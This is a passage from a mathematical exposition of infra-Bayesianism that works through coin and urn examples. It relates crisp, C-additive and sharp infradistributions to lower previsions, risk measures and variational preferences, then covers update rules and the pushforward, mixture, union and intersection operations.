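A crisp infradistribution lets one take constants and positive factors out of the expectation. This simplifies problems with discounted rewards, where the reward so far is a constant and the discount is a factor. Suppose an agent has already received 0.5 and discounts the next reward by 0.9. If that reward is 1 when the coin with p between 0.3 and 0.6 lands heads, the total is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77. Credal sets are also enough for a good deal of learning theory. The third part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses only credal sets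 to define its decision rule and notion of regret.

### What a non-crisp set promises

A credal set makes a claim about the world, namely that the true distribution is one of its members. It is less obvious what a set with other scales and offsets claims. A reader put this objection to Kosoy in a discussion of a betting example. An agent has half a dollar and may stake any part of it at even odds on one of two outcomes, 0 and 1. Its set consists of a mass of 3 on outcome 0, a mass of 1 on outcome 1, and their mixtures. If it stakes s on outcome 1, the worst case is

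min(3(0.5 − s), 0.5 + s),

which is highest at s = 0.25, where both terms are 0.75. No credal set would single out this stake, because the worst-case value of staking s on a given outcome is then a straight line in s, so staking nothing or staking everything is at least as good. The reader's complaint was that the masses seemed to rationalise the agent's behaviour, when they should have come from the facts of the situation.

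Kosoy replied that a credal set amounts to a promise that if the true distribution is in the set, the expected reward is at least the worst-case value. Otherwise, there is no promise. A non-crisp infradistribution gives a lower bound that varies with the true distribution. It resembles a fuzzy set, to which things can belong by degrees, and the name "crisp" comes from this contrast.

The bounds follow from m(f) + b ≥ h(f). Suppose the agent assigns an option the value v, and the true distribution is μ.

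| Type | If the set contains | The true expected reward is at least |
|---|---|---|
| C-additive | (μ, b) | v − b |
| Homogeneous | (λμ, 0) | v/λ |
| Cohomogeneous | (λμ, 1 − λ) | 1 − (1 − v)/λ |

In the betting example, v = 0.75. If outcome 0 is certain, λ = 3 and the bound is 0.25, which is exactly what the agent has left after losing its stake. If outcome 1 is certain, the bound is 0.75, which is also exact.

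The reply explains what such a set commits the agent to, but not where the scales and offsets come from. After an update, they record earlier probabilities and rewards. If the agent starts with such a set, its scales and offsets need some other justification. A credal set doesn't need one.

### Sharp infradistributions

A sharp infradistribution specifies only a set C of possible outcomes, which does not have to be convex. On the interval [0, 1], for example, C could contain only 0.2 and 0.9, and then h(f) is the smaller of f(0.2) and f(0.9). If C has a single member, the infradistribution is the probability distribution concentrated at that point.

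Kosoy and Appel show that sharp infradistributions are extreme points among the crisp ones, meaning that no mixture of different crisp infradistributions produces them. Distributions concentrated on one outcome have the same role among probability distributions. The coin with p between 0.3 and 0.6 is not extreme, since

h(f) = 0.3x + 0.4y + 0.3·min(x, y).

It is a mixture of certain heads with weight 0.3, certain tails with weight 0.4, and complete ignorance with weight 0.3.

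Some extreme points are not sharp. With outcomes a, b and c, take the set of all mixtures of "a for certain" and the distribution (0, 0.4, 0.6). It is not sharp, because it does not contain "b for certain". To see that it is extreme, suppose it were a mixture of two crisp sets. Both would have to contain "a for certain", because no other distributions average to it. Mixing that point with any member of either set must give a point of the original set, where b and c are always in the ratio 2 to 3. So every member of both sets has that ratio, and both sets turn out to equal the original.

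### Scale and offset adding up to at most 1

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one can also read an a-measure with λ + b ≤ 1 as an ordinary probability distribution over a space with two extra outcomes. One has reward 1 and probability b, and the other has reward 0 and probability 1 − λ − b.

The raw update of a probability distribution always has this form. With g = 0.5, it turns μ1 into (0.1, 0.4; 0.25). In the resulting game, the agent reaches a or b with probability 0.5, receives 1 with probability 0.25, and receives 0 with probability 0.25. This is equivalent to the original game, in which c has probability 0.5 and gives 0.5.

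Sets of such a-measures need not be normalised. Here, the constant function 1 has an expectation of only 0.75. If its expectation is 1, every minimal point has λ + b = 1, so the infradistributions in this class are exactly the cohomogeneous ones. Appel prefers this class for studying how infradistributions combine, because the extra outcomes let him treat scales and offsets as probabilities.

### Ultradistributions

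An ultradistribution is the optimistic counterpart of an infradistribution. It assigns a reward function f the largest value of m(f) + b over a set of points (m, b) whose offsets b are at most 0. Adding copies of a point with lower offsets never changes this maximum, so the set includes all of them, and its maximal points replace the minimal points used for infradistributions. The functional is convex, and the duality between sets and functionals still holds.

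One credal set gives both kinds of functional. The distribution with the lowest expected value of −f has the highest expected value of f, so the best-case expectation is the functional h′ from the duality:

h′(f) = −h(−f).

For the coin with p between 0.3 and 0.6, a bet on heads has h = 0.3. The reward −1 on heads has a worst case of −0.6, so h′ = 0.6. This upper value also follows from the bet on tails, which has an expected value of at least 0.4. The two bets together always pay 1, so the bet on heads has an expected value of at most 0.6. The functionals h and h′ agree for every f exactly when the set contains a single distribution. In the literature on imprecise probability, they are called the lower and upper prevision.

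For other infradistributions, −h(−f) is still a best case over the same measures, with the signs of the offsets reversed, but it need not be normalised. For example, the updated set for g = 0 has h(−1) = −1.6, so −h(−f) is 1.6 when f is the constant 1.

### Contributions in infra-Bayesian logic

Kosoy and Appel had no particular use for ultradistributions in 2020, but Kosoy later based infra-Bayesian logic on them. This logic is a formal language for describing hypotheses, and it could provide a way to measure their complexity. It uses contributions, which are measures with a total mass of at most 1. A homogeneous ultracontribution is a nonempty closed convex set of contributions that also contains every measure smaller than one of its members. Including the smaller measures does not change the best-case expected reward, because removing mass never raises the expectation of a nonnegative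 reward.

In this logic, "and" means the intersection of two sets, and "or" means the convex hull of their union. The zero measure belongs to every set, so even contradictory hypotheses have a nonempty intersection. For example, a coin with p = 0.3 corresponds to the measures with at most 0.3 on heads and at most 0.7 on tails. A coin with p = 0.6 corresponds to those with at most 0.6 on heads and at most 0.4 on tails. The intersection contains the measures with at most 0.3 on heads and at most 0.4 on tails. The largest total mass of any measure in it, 0.7, measures how compatible the two hypotheses are. The intersection of "heads for certain" and "tails for certain" contains only the zero measure, which represents a false statement.

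The logic lacks some laws of ordinary logic, such as the distributivity of "and" over "or". Let F be the fair coin, whose set contains the contributions with mass at most 0.5 on each side. "Heads or tails" contains every contribution, so "F and (heads or tails)" is F, which contains a measure of total mass 1. But "(F and heads) or (F and tails)" contains only measures of total mass at most 0.5.

Conjunction is also discontinuous. On the interval [0, 1], the statement "the outcome is 1/n" approaches "the outcome is 0" as n grows, but the conjunction of the two is false for every n, so it does not approach "the outcome is 0". This was one obstacle in a follow-up project on semantics for the full logic, in which one can also make statements about statements. The project did not produce a semantics that works, although the simpler first-order version works on finite sets.

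## Lower previsions, sublinear expectations and risk measures

Worst-case expectations are much older than infra-Bayesianism. Statisticians have used them to price gambles, economists to model choices, and financial mathematicians to decide how much capital a bank should hold. Their theories closely match the types in the previous section, although some use losses instead of rewards, which reverses the signs.

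### Buying and selling prices

Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability defines previsions as prices. A gamble is a bounded reward function f. Its lower prevision P(f) is the highest price at which someone is willing to buy it, and its upper prevision is the lowest price at which she is willing to sell it. For the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6, she buys a bet on heads for up to 0.3, sells it for 0.6 or more, and does not trade at prices in between. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) explains that buying f for s is the same as selling −f for −s, so the upper prevision is −P(−f).

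If the gambles form a linear space, a lower prevision is coherent, Walley's standard of rationality, exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. P(f) is at least the infimum of f.
2. P(af) = a·P(f) for every a ≥ 0.
3. P(f + g) ≥ P(f) + P(g).

These three conditions define crisp infradistributions. For a constant c, condition 1 gives P(c) ≥ c and P(−c) ≥ −c, and condition 3 gives P(c) + P(−c) ≤ P(0) = 0, so P(c) = c. Condition 3 then gives P(f + c) ≥ P(f) + c. Applying it to f + c and −c gives P(f) ≥ P(f + c) − c, so P(f + c) = P(f) + c. Monotonicity follows because P(f) ≥ P(g) + P(f − g) ≥ P(g) whenever f ≥ g, and concavity follows from conditions 2 and 3. Conversely, every crisp infradistribution meets the three conditions.

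The lower envelope theorem is the counterpart of the duality for infradistributions. It matches each coherent lower prevision with exactly one nonempty closed convex set of linear previsions, which are expectation functionals. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) derives the theorem from the Hahn–Banach theorem and calls such a set a "credal set", a name it takes from the philosopher Isaac Levi.

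With finitely many outcomes, Walley's coherent lower previsions are the same as crisp infradistributions. On infinite spaces, Walley's gambles need not be continuous, and a linear prevision may be only finitely additive. The functional that assigns each bounded sequence its lower limit is therefore a coherent lower prevision on the integers, although no set of a-measures produces it.

### Choices and capital

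Gilboa and Schmeidler began in 1989 with preferences between options. The independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory says that mixing two options with a third never changes which of the two an agent prefers. Preferences between bets on the coin violate this axiom. A bet on tails is worth 0.4 and a bet on heads 0.3, but mixing each evenly with the bet on tails makes them worth 0.4 and 0.5 respectively, which reverses the preference.

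Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the third option, which is mixed with each of the other two, is constant. They call this certainty-independence. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that an agent who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Together with some standard assumptions, these axioms imply that the agent maximises the worst-case expected utility over a convex set of priors, and that her preferences determine this set uniquely. Certainty-independence corresponds to the crisp identity h(c + af) = c + a·h(f).

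In finance, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath introduced coherent risk measures in the late 1990s. The risk ρ(f) of a position f is the amount of cash its owner must add to make it acceptable to a regulator. *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity* (El Karoui and Ravanelli, 2007) lists the axioms. A coherent ρ is convex, decreasing, positively homogeneous (ρ(af) = a·ρ(f) for a ≥ 0) and cash-additive (ρ(f + m) = ρ(f) − m). With ρ = −h, these become the properties of a crisp h.

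For example, suppose a position gains 10 if the coin lands heads and loses 10 if it lands tails. The worst case is p = 0.3, with an expected value of −4, so the owner must add 4. The position then pays 14 or −6, and its worst-case value is 0.3 × 14 − 0.7 × 6 = 0.

Average value-at-risk is a widely used coherent risk measure that averages the reward over the worst cases, up to a fixed share of the total probability. Suppose the rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 are equally likely. The average over the worst half is (0 + 1/3)/2 = 1/6, while the ordinary average is 1/2. The value 1/6 is also the lowest expected reward over the credal set of all distributions that give each outcome a probability of at most 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The distribution that attains it puts 0.5 on the reward 0 and 0.5 on the reward 1/3.

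One can also compute the value without searching through distributions, by maximizing over all numbers t the quantity t minus twice the average shortfall of the reward below t. At t = 1/3, only the reward 0 falls short, by 1/3, so the average shortfall is 1/12 and the result is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020) connects a wider class of risk measures to this formula, which it credits to Rockafellar.

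The mathematician Shige Peng works with losses, assigning each loss X its largest expected value over a set of probabilities. This sublinear expectation is monotone, preserves constants, is subadditive and scales with positive factors. *G-Brownian Motion and Dynamic Risk Measure under Volatility Uncertainty* (2007) describes a risk supervisor who cannot decide which probability to adopt, and the size of the set measures this uncertainty. Peng proves that every functional with these four properties is a maximum over some set of finitely additive probabilities. He and others have built limit theorems on this basis, using their own notion of independence.

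Peng's book *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty* (2010) notes that, without further assumptions, the linear expectations in the set are only guaranteed to be finitely additive. *Tightness, weak compactness of nonlinear expectations and application to CLT* (2010) uses regularity, which means that when losses decrease to 0, their expectations do too. Each linear expectation in the set then has the same property, which makes it countably additive. For rewards, regularity becomes continuity from below at 0, which complete ignorance about the integers lacks.

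### Penalties on distributions

Föllmer and Schied's convex risk measures keep the other axioms but drop ρ(af) = a·ρ(f). They suit a market in which a position ten times as large may need more than ten times the capital, for instance because it is harder to sell. By their theorem, as El Karoui and Ravanelli present it,

ρ(f) = the maximum of Q(−f) − α(Q) over all Q,

where Q ranges over finitely additive probabilities and α(Q) is a penalty, which may be infinite. The smallest penalty that works is the supremum of Q(−f) − ρ(f) over all f. Substituting ρ = −h gives

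h(f) = the minimum of Q(f) + α(Q), and α(Q) = the supremum of h(f) − Q(f).

The second formula is the formula for the smallest offset b*(Q) from the duality between sets and functionals. A convex risk measure ρ with ρ(0) = 0 is therefore a C-additive h with the opposite sign, and its penalty is the offset b. If ρ is continuous from below, only countably additive probabilities have finite penalties.

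The result that h(c) = c for all constants implies h(c + f) = c + h(f) also has an earlier counterpart. *Kolmogorov type and general extension results for nonlinear expectations* (2015) derives this translation property for convex expectations, the version for losses, by showing that every linear functional with a finite penalty preserves constants. *Limit theorems under nonlinear expectations dominated by sublinear expectations* (2025) replaces the penalty at P with the lowest limit of the penalties at distributions that converge to P, which has the same effect as closing a set of a-measures. For example, if the coins with 0.3 < p ≤ 0.6 have penalty 0 and the coin with p = 0.3 has penalty 1, the corrected penalty at 0.3 is 0, and no expectation changes.

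Economists reached the same functional in 2006, when Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced variational preferences. In the notation of *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008), the agent values an option at the minimum, over all probability distributions p, of its expected utility under p plus c(p). The function c is convex and lower semicontinuous, with infimum 0. Maxmin expected utility is the case in which c is 0 on the credal set and infinite elsewhere.

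The preferences determine the penalty function c uniquely if the utility function is unbounded above or below, but may not if it is bounded. For example, if utilities lie between 0 and 1, the coin with bias between 0.3 and 0.6 gives the same preferences whether the distribution (0.8, 0.2) has an infinite penalty or a penalty of 0.2. The August and December definitions of an infradistribution differ in exactly such cases, and only the December definition treats the two penalties as giving different hypotheses.

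The entropic risk measure, for example, penalizes each distribution by how far it is from a reference distribution, using a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let the reference be a fair coin, with a reward of 1 on heads and 0 on tails.

| Chance of heads | Expected reward | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.420 |
| 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
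| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.393 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The minimum is 0.380, at the distribution that weights each side in proportion to exp(−reward). The closed formula is h(f) = −ln E[exp(−f)], where E is the average under the fair coin. Here it gives −ln((1 + 0.368)/2) = 0.380.

Adding 1 to both rewards raises the value by exactly 1, but doubling the rewards raises it only to 0.566, so h is C-additive but not crisp. Certainty-independence also fails. The agent prefers a sure 0.4 to this bet, but if we mix each with a sure 0 that has weight 0.9, the sure amount becomes 0.04 and the bet becomes worth 0.049, so the preference reverses. Economists call this model multiplier preferences, and Hansen and Sargent use it for agents who do not fully trust their reference model.

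### Scales of at most 1

Cash-additivity equates a dollar held today with a dollar paid when the position matures. El Karoui and Ravanelli object that this ignores interest, especially when the rate is unknown. They require only that adding m ≥ 0 to a position lowers its risk by at most m, that is, h(f + m) ≤ h(f) + m. For a monotone h, this is the 1-Lipschitz condition.

Suppose the discount factor lies between 0.9 and 1. In the worst case, a sure gain of 100 is worth 90 and a sure loss of 100 is worth −100. The a-measures have scales from 0.9 to 1 and offsets of 0. El Karoui and Ravanelli prove that in general a cash-subadditive risk measure is a worst case over measures of total mass between 0 and 1, each with a penalty.

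Their proof restores cash-additivity by enlarging the space. We can do this by adding one outcome that pays r and setting ĥ(f, r) = h(f − r) + r. Adding a constant to all rewards, including r, adds the same constant to ĥ, and ĥ(f, 0) = h(f). The known theorem for convex risk measures then applies to ĥ, and the extra outcome receives the missing mass. When c paid 1 in the three-outcome game, one corner of the updated set was (0.125, 0.5; 0.375). In the enlarged space, it becomes the probability distribution (0.125, 0.5, 0.375) with a penalty of 0.375.

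Cash-subadditive risk measures are a broader class than 1-Lipschitz infradistributions, because an infradistribution must give the constant 1 the value 1. The discount example gives it 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 would produce scales up to 1.11, so the result would no longer be 1-Lipschitz. The broader class corresponds to inframeasures with scales of at most 1.

The table lists the sign conventions. Its last row gives the value of a reward of 1 on heads for the coin whose probability of heads ranges from 0.3 to 0.6.

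| Type | h(f), smallest expected value | −h(f), capital needed | −h(−f), largest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Lower previsions, maxmin expected utility | Coherent risk measures | Upper previsions, sublinear expectations |
| C-additive | Variational preferences | Convex risk measures | Convex expectations |
| 1-Lipschitz | | Cash-subadditive risk measures | |
| Value for the coin | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

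Gelb's version of infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent minimises a loss, uses the last column. None of these theories allows a scale above 1, which an agent can easily reach by updating a credal set with g = 0.

### Is the update rule new?

Kosoy and Appel did not claim their basic theorems as new. They developed the ideas independently and only later found imprecise probability and Peng's work. The two main innovations they claimed were the extra data that makes updating dynamically consistent and the link to reinforcement learning.

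Offsets had already appeared in convex risk measures and, separately, scales below 1 had appeared in cash-subadditive ones. The remaining question is whether anyone had used either to update.

The usual update in imprecise probability, Walley's generalised Bayes rule, does not need it. The rule defines the value of a bet f after an event B as the number v that makes the gamble "f − v if B happens, 0 otherwise" worth 0. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) includes this rule among its axioms for conditional lower previsions. In the three-outcome game, v is 0.2 for the bet on a and 0.25 for the bet on b. Full Bayesian updating gives the same values, so Walley's rule also reverses the plan.

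A crisp h lets us add v to that gamble and write the rule as

h(f on B, v elsewhere) = v.

For each bet, the rule therefore assumes that the reward off the event is that bet's own conditional value, whereas the consistent update uses the same off-event reward g for all bets. Using a common g goes back at least to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). According to *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, they thought the best possible prize was the natural choice of g for a pessimistic agent, who is then disappointed that the event occurred. Kosoy and Appel's preference for g = 1 agrees with this.

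Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, solved the consistency problem differently, by discarding some of the distributions. In their example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow, and the chance of drawing red lies between 1/4 and 5/12. The agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow and bets on black or red. Full Bayesian updating favours black whatever yellow pays. But if yellow pays 1, the best plan before the draw is to bet on red.

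In the game where yellow pays 0, Hanany and Klibanoff keep the distributions whose updated chance of black is between 1/2 and 4/7. In the game where yellow pays 1, they keep those between 4/9 and 1/2. If we add a third option that pays 19/36 on both black and red, they must narrow the first range to between 19/36 and 4/7, and the second to between 4/9 and 17/36. Otherwise the agent would switch to the new option, which was not the best plan in either game. They prove that if the updated beliefs must be a set of distributions, no consistent rule can ignore which options are available.

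A-measures do not have this problem. Before rescaling, the corners of the set, written as (mass on black, mass on red; offset), are (1/3, 1/4; 0) and (1/3, 5/12; 0) if yellow pays 0. If yellow pays 1, they are (1/3, 1/4; 5/12) and (1/3, 5/12; 1/4).

| Yellow pays | Bet on black | Bet on red | 19/36 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.646 |

The agent keeps to its plan in both games. The set depends only on what yellow pays, so it stays the same whether or not the third option exists.

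Hanany and Klibanoff's 2008 paper describes a rule of this kind, which Machina and Schmeidler use to evaluate an option after an event. The rule keeps the original preferences and combines the new option on the event with the planned outcome off it. Hanany and Klibanoff agree that the rule is consistent, but reject it because the resulting preference need not be variational. They argue that if a model's properties were appealing before the observation, it would be odd to give them up afterwards.

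With a-measures we can see why the rule leaves the class. The update turns a distribution μ with penalty c(μ) into a measure whose scale is the probability that μ gave to the event, and these scales generally differ. Kosoy and Appel therefore enlarged the class to a single one with arbitrary scales and offsets, which is closed under the update and has a duality theorem for all its members. Their claim to novelty seems to hold for this step, but it does not hold for the preferences that the update produces, which economists had already described.

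For multiplier preferences the two approaches agree. In their 2008 paper, Hanany and Klibanoff update the reference distribution by Bayes' rule and leave the rest alone. The a-measure update gives

−ln(q(B)·E[exp(−f) | B] + K),

apart from rescaling, where q is the reference distribution, B is the event and K depends only on g. Every choice of g therefore ranks bets in the same order as the Bayesian update. The functional itself is no longer C-additive, because K does not change when we add a constant to f.

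*Dynamic risk measures* (2010) defines a dynamic convex risk measure as a sequence of conditional convex risk measures, one for each time. Each is cash-additive, so the scale is 1 after every observation. Time consistency restricts which sequences one may use. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) reports that Föllmer and Penner connected its strong form to a recursion and to Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming. For credal sets, the recursive approach limits the agent to rectangular sets. Kosoy and Appel's update works for any starting set, but the agent has to know the off-event reward g.

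Tutsch (2008), in *Update rules for convex risk measures*, asked how to update a convex risk measure when information arrives, and compared time consistency with a forward-looking alternative. Roorda and Schumacher (2015), in *Weakly Time Consistent Concave Valuations and their Dual Representations*, worked with convex risk measures in the positive sign convention, which are C-additive functionals h. They identified which features of a valuation determine its unique consistent update under weaker notions of consistency. These results are close to the claim about updating, but they concern functionals that remain C-additive.

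Giving up complete preferences can also avoid the inconsistency. *Updating variational (Bewley) preferences* (Faro and Santos, 2021) studies agents who rank one option above another only if it is better under every distribution, after allowing for penalties. For these agents, full Bayesian updating of the penalty is dynamically consistent. In the simplest case, without penalties, this is because conditioning a single distribution never changes its ranking of two plans that agree off the event, so a ranking shared by all the distributions is preserved. In the three-outcome game, the bet on b is better under μ1 and the bet on a is better under μ2, so such an agent has no preference between the bets before or after the observation.

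### The link to learning

The second claim, about reinforcement learning, depends on what one counts. Robust Markov decision processes, in which an agent plans for the worst transition probabilities in a set, were already well established in 2020. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2021) trained agents to minimise a time-consistent convex risk measure without a model of the environment, using dynamic programming and policy gradients (adjusting the policy in small steps that lower the risk). These agents use C-additive functionals to express an attitude to risk, whereas in infra-Bayesianism a functional is a hypothesis about the world, which an agent can hold alongside rivals and test against observations.

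Earlier work on learning with such functionals also had different aims. In *Merging of Opinions under Uncertainty*, Bier and Engelage (2010) found that agents with dynamic variational preferences come to behave like expected utility maximisers who know the true distribution, because all the uncertainty disappears in the limit. Under Kosoy's hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0, the agent learns nothing about the next odd bit however many bits it sees, and the theory still has to guarantee it a good reward.

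The 2026 program of Aryal and colleagues is one learner that uses the full form, with scales and offsets. They cite Walley's and Levi's books and a 2026 paper by Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian that gives credal sets a foundation in domain theory. Appel had already extended the duality to that setting.

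## Pushforward, mixture, union, intersection and pullback

An agent with several sources of information has to combine them into one belief, and sometimes has to turn a belief about one quantity into a belief about another. Five operations on infradistributions cover most of these cases. Pushforward and mixture generalise familiar operations on probability distributions. Union and pullback have no such counterpart, because they usually return a set rather than a single distribution, even when applied to single distributions.

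Kosoy and Appel define most operations on functionals first, where the formulas are short. They then guess what the operation does to sets and compute the worst-case expectations over the guessed set. The guess is right if these expectations match the functional for every reward function. The guessed set need not be closed, convex or upper-complete, because completing it doesn't change the expectations.

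### Pushforward

Suppose the agent has a belief h about x, and a continuous map g turns each x into an outcome g(x) in another space. The pushforward of h is the resulting belief about g(x). It gives a reward function f the value

h(f∘g),

where f∘g is the reward function that pays f(g(x)) at x. The set form moves the mass that each measure puts at x to g(x) and leaves the offset alone. The expectations match, because f has the same integral against the moved mass as f∘g has against the original mass.

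For example, the credal set from the three-outcome game contains μ1 = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), μ2 = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and their mixtures. Let g send a and b to "not c" and c to itself. The probability of "not c" is 0.5 under the pushforward of μ1 and 0.8 under the pushforward of μ2. The agent therefore has the same belief about whether c happens as it has about a coin with p between 0.5 and 0.8.

The map must be continuous because h is defined only for continuous reward functions. If g sends 0 to one outcome and every other point of [0, 1] to a second outcome, then a reward for the second outcome, as a function of x, jumps at 0. h assigns no value to that function.

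In the August version, the moved set also needs an upper completion whenever g misses some outcomes. An August set must contain signed measures with negative mass at every outcome, and moving mass along g puts none at the outcomes g misses. In the December version, the moved set is already upper-complete.

### Mixture

A mixture describes an agent that has a probability for each of several hypotheses, but may be uncertain in the Knightian sense within each one. If hypothesis i has weight ζᵢ and functional hᵢ, the mixture is

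h(f) = ζ₁h₁(f) + ζ₂h₂(f) + …

The set form of the mixture contains every a-measure obtained by choosing one a-measure from each hypothesis's set and averaging them with the same weights. The worst case is then taken over the choice of a-measure from each set, while the weights stay fixed.

The first hypothesis is the coin with p in [0.3, 0.6], and the second is a coin with p in [0.5, 0.8]. In their equal-weight mixture, the lowest chance of heads is (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4 and the highest is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. The table compares this mixture with the union and intersection of the two hypotheses.

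| Belief | Chance of heads | Value of a bet on heads | Value of a bet on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second hypothesis | [0.5, 0.8] | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Union | [0.3, 0.8] | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Even mixture | [0.4, 0.7] | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Intersection | [0.5, 0.6] | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The union of two infradistributions assigns each reward function the smaller of its two values, a mixture assigns a weighted average of them, and the intersection, if it exists, assigns at least the larger. The value under a mixture is therefore at least the value under the union and at most the value under the intersection.

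The sum may diverge when there are infinitely many hypotheses. In a world with one outcome, a reward function is a single number r. Suppose hypothesis i has weight 2⁻ⁱ and assigns r the value r if r is positive and 4ⁱr if r is negative. At r = −1, hypothesis i contributes −2ⁱ, so the sum is −∞. Kosoy and Appel therefore require the average Lipschitz constant, ζ₁L₁ + ζ₂L₂ + …, to be finite, where Lᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of hᵢ. The individual constants may still grow without limit. For example, if we replace 4ⁱ with 1.5ⁱ, the average is 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 3, and the mixture assigns r = −1 the value −3.

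Updating can produce large Lipschitz constants. After an update with g = 0, the scales can be as large as the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability that the hypothesis gave the observation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, all the values do too, so the mixture always exists, though it may not be Lipschitz.

Pushforward commutes with mixture. The proof takes one line using functionals, because both orders give f the value ζ₁h₁(f∘g) + ζ₂h₂(f∘g) + …. Proving it using the convex sets takes much more work.

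### Union

The union suits an agent that knows one of two hypotheses is right but has no probability for either. It commits the agent to nothing that the two hypotheses do not both guarantee, so its functional is

h(f) = min(h₁(f), h₂(f)).

In terms of sets, the union of two infradistributions is H₁ ∪ H₂, usually followed by taking the convex hull. If one source puts a coin's chance of heads in [0.1, 0.2] and another in [0.5, 0.8], the combined infradistribution allows every chance from 0.1 to 0.8, including values such as 0.35 that both sources rule out.

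A union of infinitely many hypotheses exists if their Lipschitz constants share a bound and, for every ε, a single compact set is an almost-support for all of them. The second condition fails if, for example, hypothesis n assigns probability 1 to the positive integer n. Each hypothesis is an ordinary distribution, but the union over all n is complete ignorance about the positive integers, which the December definition excludes.

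Unions also behave differently in the two versions of the theory, and translating August sets into December sets does not preserve them. Suppose that, in the world with one outcome, one hypothesis assigns a reward r the value r and the other assigns it min(2r, ½ + ½r). For rewards between 0 and 1 the second value is never lower, so the union is r, and its set in the August version has the single minimal point (1, 0). If we translate both hypotheses into December sets before taking the union, the union keeps the point (½, ½) from the second hypothesis. It then gives r = 2 the value 1.5, whereas translating the August union gives 2.

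### Intersection

An agent that trusts both sources can take the intersection. If the chance of heads lies in [0.3, 0.6] and also in [0.5, 0.8], it lies in [0.5, 0.6]. In set form, this is H₁ ∩ H₂, which is already closed, convex and upper-complete.

Intersection is harder to describe with functionals than with sets. Every point of the intersection belongs to both sets, so f is worth at least the larger of h₁(f) and h₂(f). That larger value is correct for the two coins but too low in general. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and one source guarantees that a has probability at least 0.3 while another guarantees that b has probability at least 0.4. A reward of 1 on a or b and 0 on c is worth 0.3 under the first guarantee alone and 0.4 under the second alone, but an agent that trusts both sources knows it is worth at least 0.7.

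To find the 0.7, we split the reward into parts and value each part by the source that knows more about it. The general formula is

h(f) = the supremum of p·h₁(f₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(f₂),

taken over all p between 0 and 1 and all f₁ and f₂ with p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₂ ≤ f. In the example, take p = ½, let f₁ pay 2 on a, and let f₂ pay 2 on b. Their average is the original reward, and the formula gives ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.7.

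The formula's value for f never exceeds the intersection's expectation of f. If (m, b) belongs to both sets, it assigns f₁ at least h₁(f₁) and f₂ at least h₂(f₂). Since f is at least the weighted average of f₁ and f₂, (m, b) assigns f at least the same weighted average of h₁(f₁) and h₂(f₂). Kosoy and Appel prove that the formula equals the intersection's expectation, because it is the lowest concave and monotone functional that lies above both h₁ and h₂.

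Appel and Kosoy disagree about what to call the intersection. Appel orders infradistributions by their functionals, as domain theory does, so he calls it a supremum. Kosoy prefers to order them by the size of their sets, which makes it an infimum.

### When no intersection exists

No coin has a probability of heads in both [0.1, 0.2] and [0.5, 0.8]. The formula also shows the contradiction. For t > 0, let f₁ be −t on heads and 0 on tails, let f₂ be t on heads and 0 on tails, and let p = ½. The average of f₁ and f₂ is 0 everywhere, but h₁(f₁) = −0.2t and h₂(f₂) = 0.5t. The formula therefore gives the constant 0 a value of at least 0.15t for every t > 0, so the value is infinite. In terms of Walley's prices, someone with the first belief would sell a bet on heads for 0.2 and someone with the second would buy it for 0.5, so a trader who dealt with both would gain 0.3 however the coin landed.

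The intersection is an infradistribution exactly when the formula satisfies normalisation, meaning that it gives the constants 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1. The remaining properties then follow. For instance, the Lipschitz constant is at most the larger of the two original constants. In terms of sets, H₁ and H₂ must share at least one point whose offset is 0, and at least one whose scale and offset add up to 1.

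Two crisp infradistributions pass the test whenever their credal sets share a distribution, because the shared distribution has scale 1 and offset 0. With offsets, a non-empty intersection may not be enough. One example is the intersection of the C-additive example min(x, y + 0.2), where x is the reward on heads and y the reward on tails, with the belief that the coin certainly lands tails. The only shared measure is (0, 1), and the first set contains it only with an offset of at least 0.2, so the intersection would assign the value 0.2 to a reward of 0.

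Infinitely many hypotheses have an intersection if every finite collection of them does. The points with b = 0 and the points with λ + b = 1 can be handled separately, and compactness then gives a point of each kind that all the sets share. Checking only pairs is not enough. Suppose three sources say that the outcome is "a or b", "b or c" and "a or c". Any two of them are compatible, but no outcome satisfies all three. Compactness is also needed. Any finite number of the hypotheses "the integer is at least n" are compatible, but no integer satisfies them all. The December definition excludes these hypotheses.

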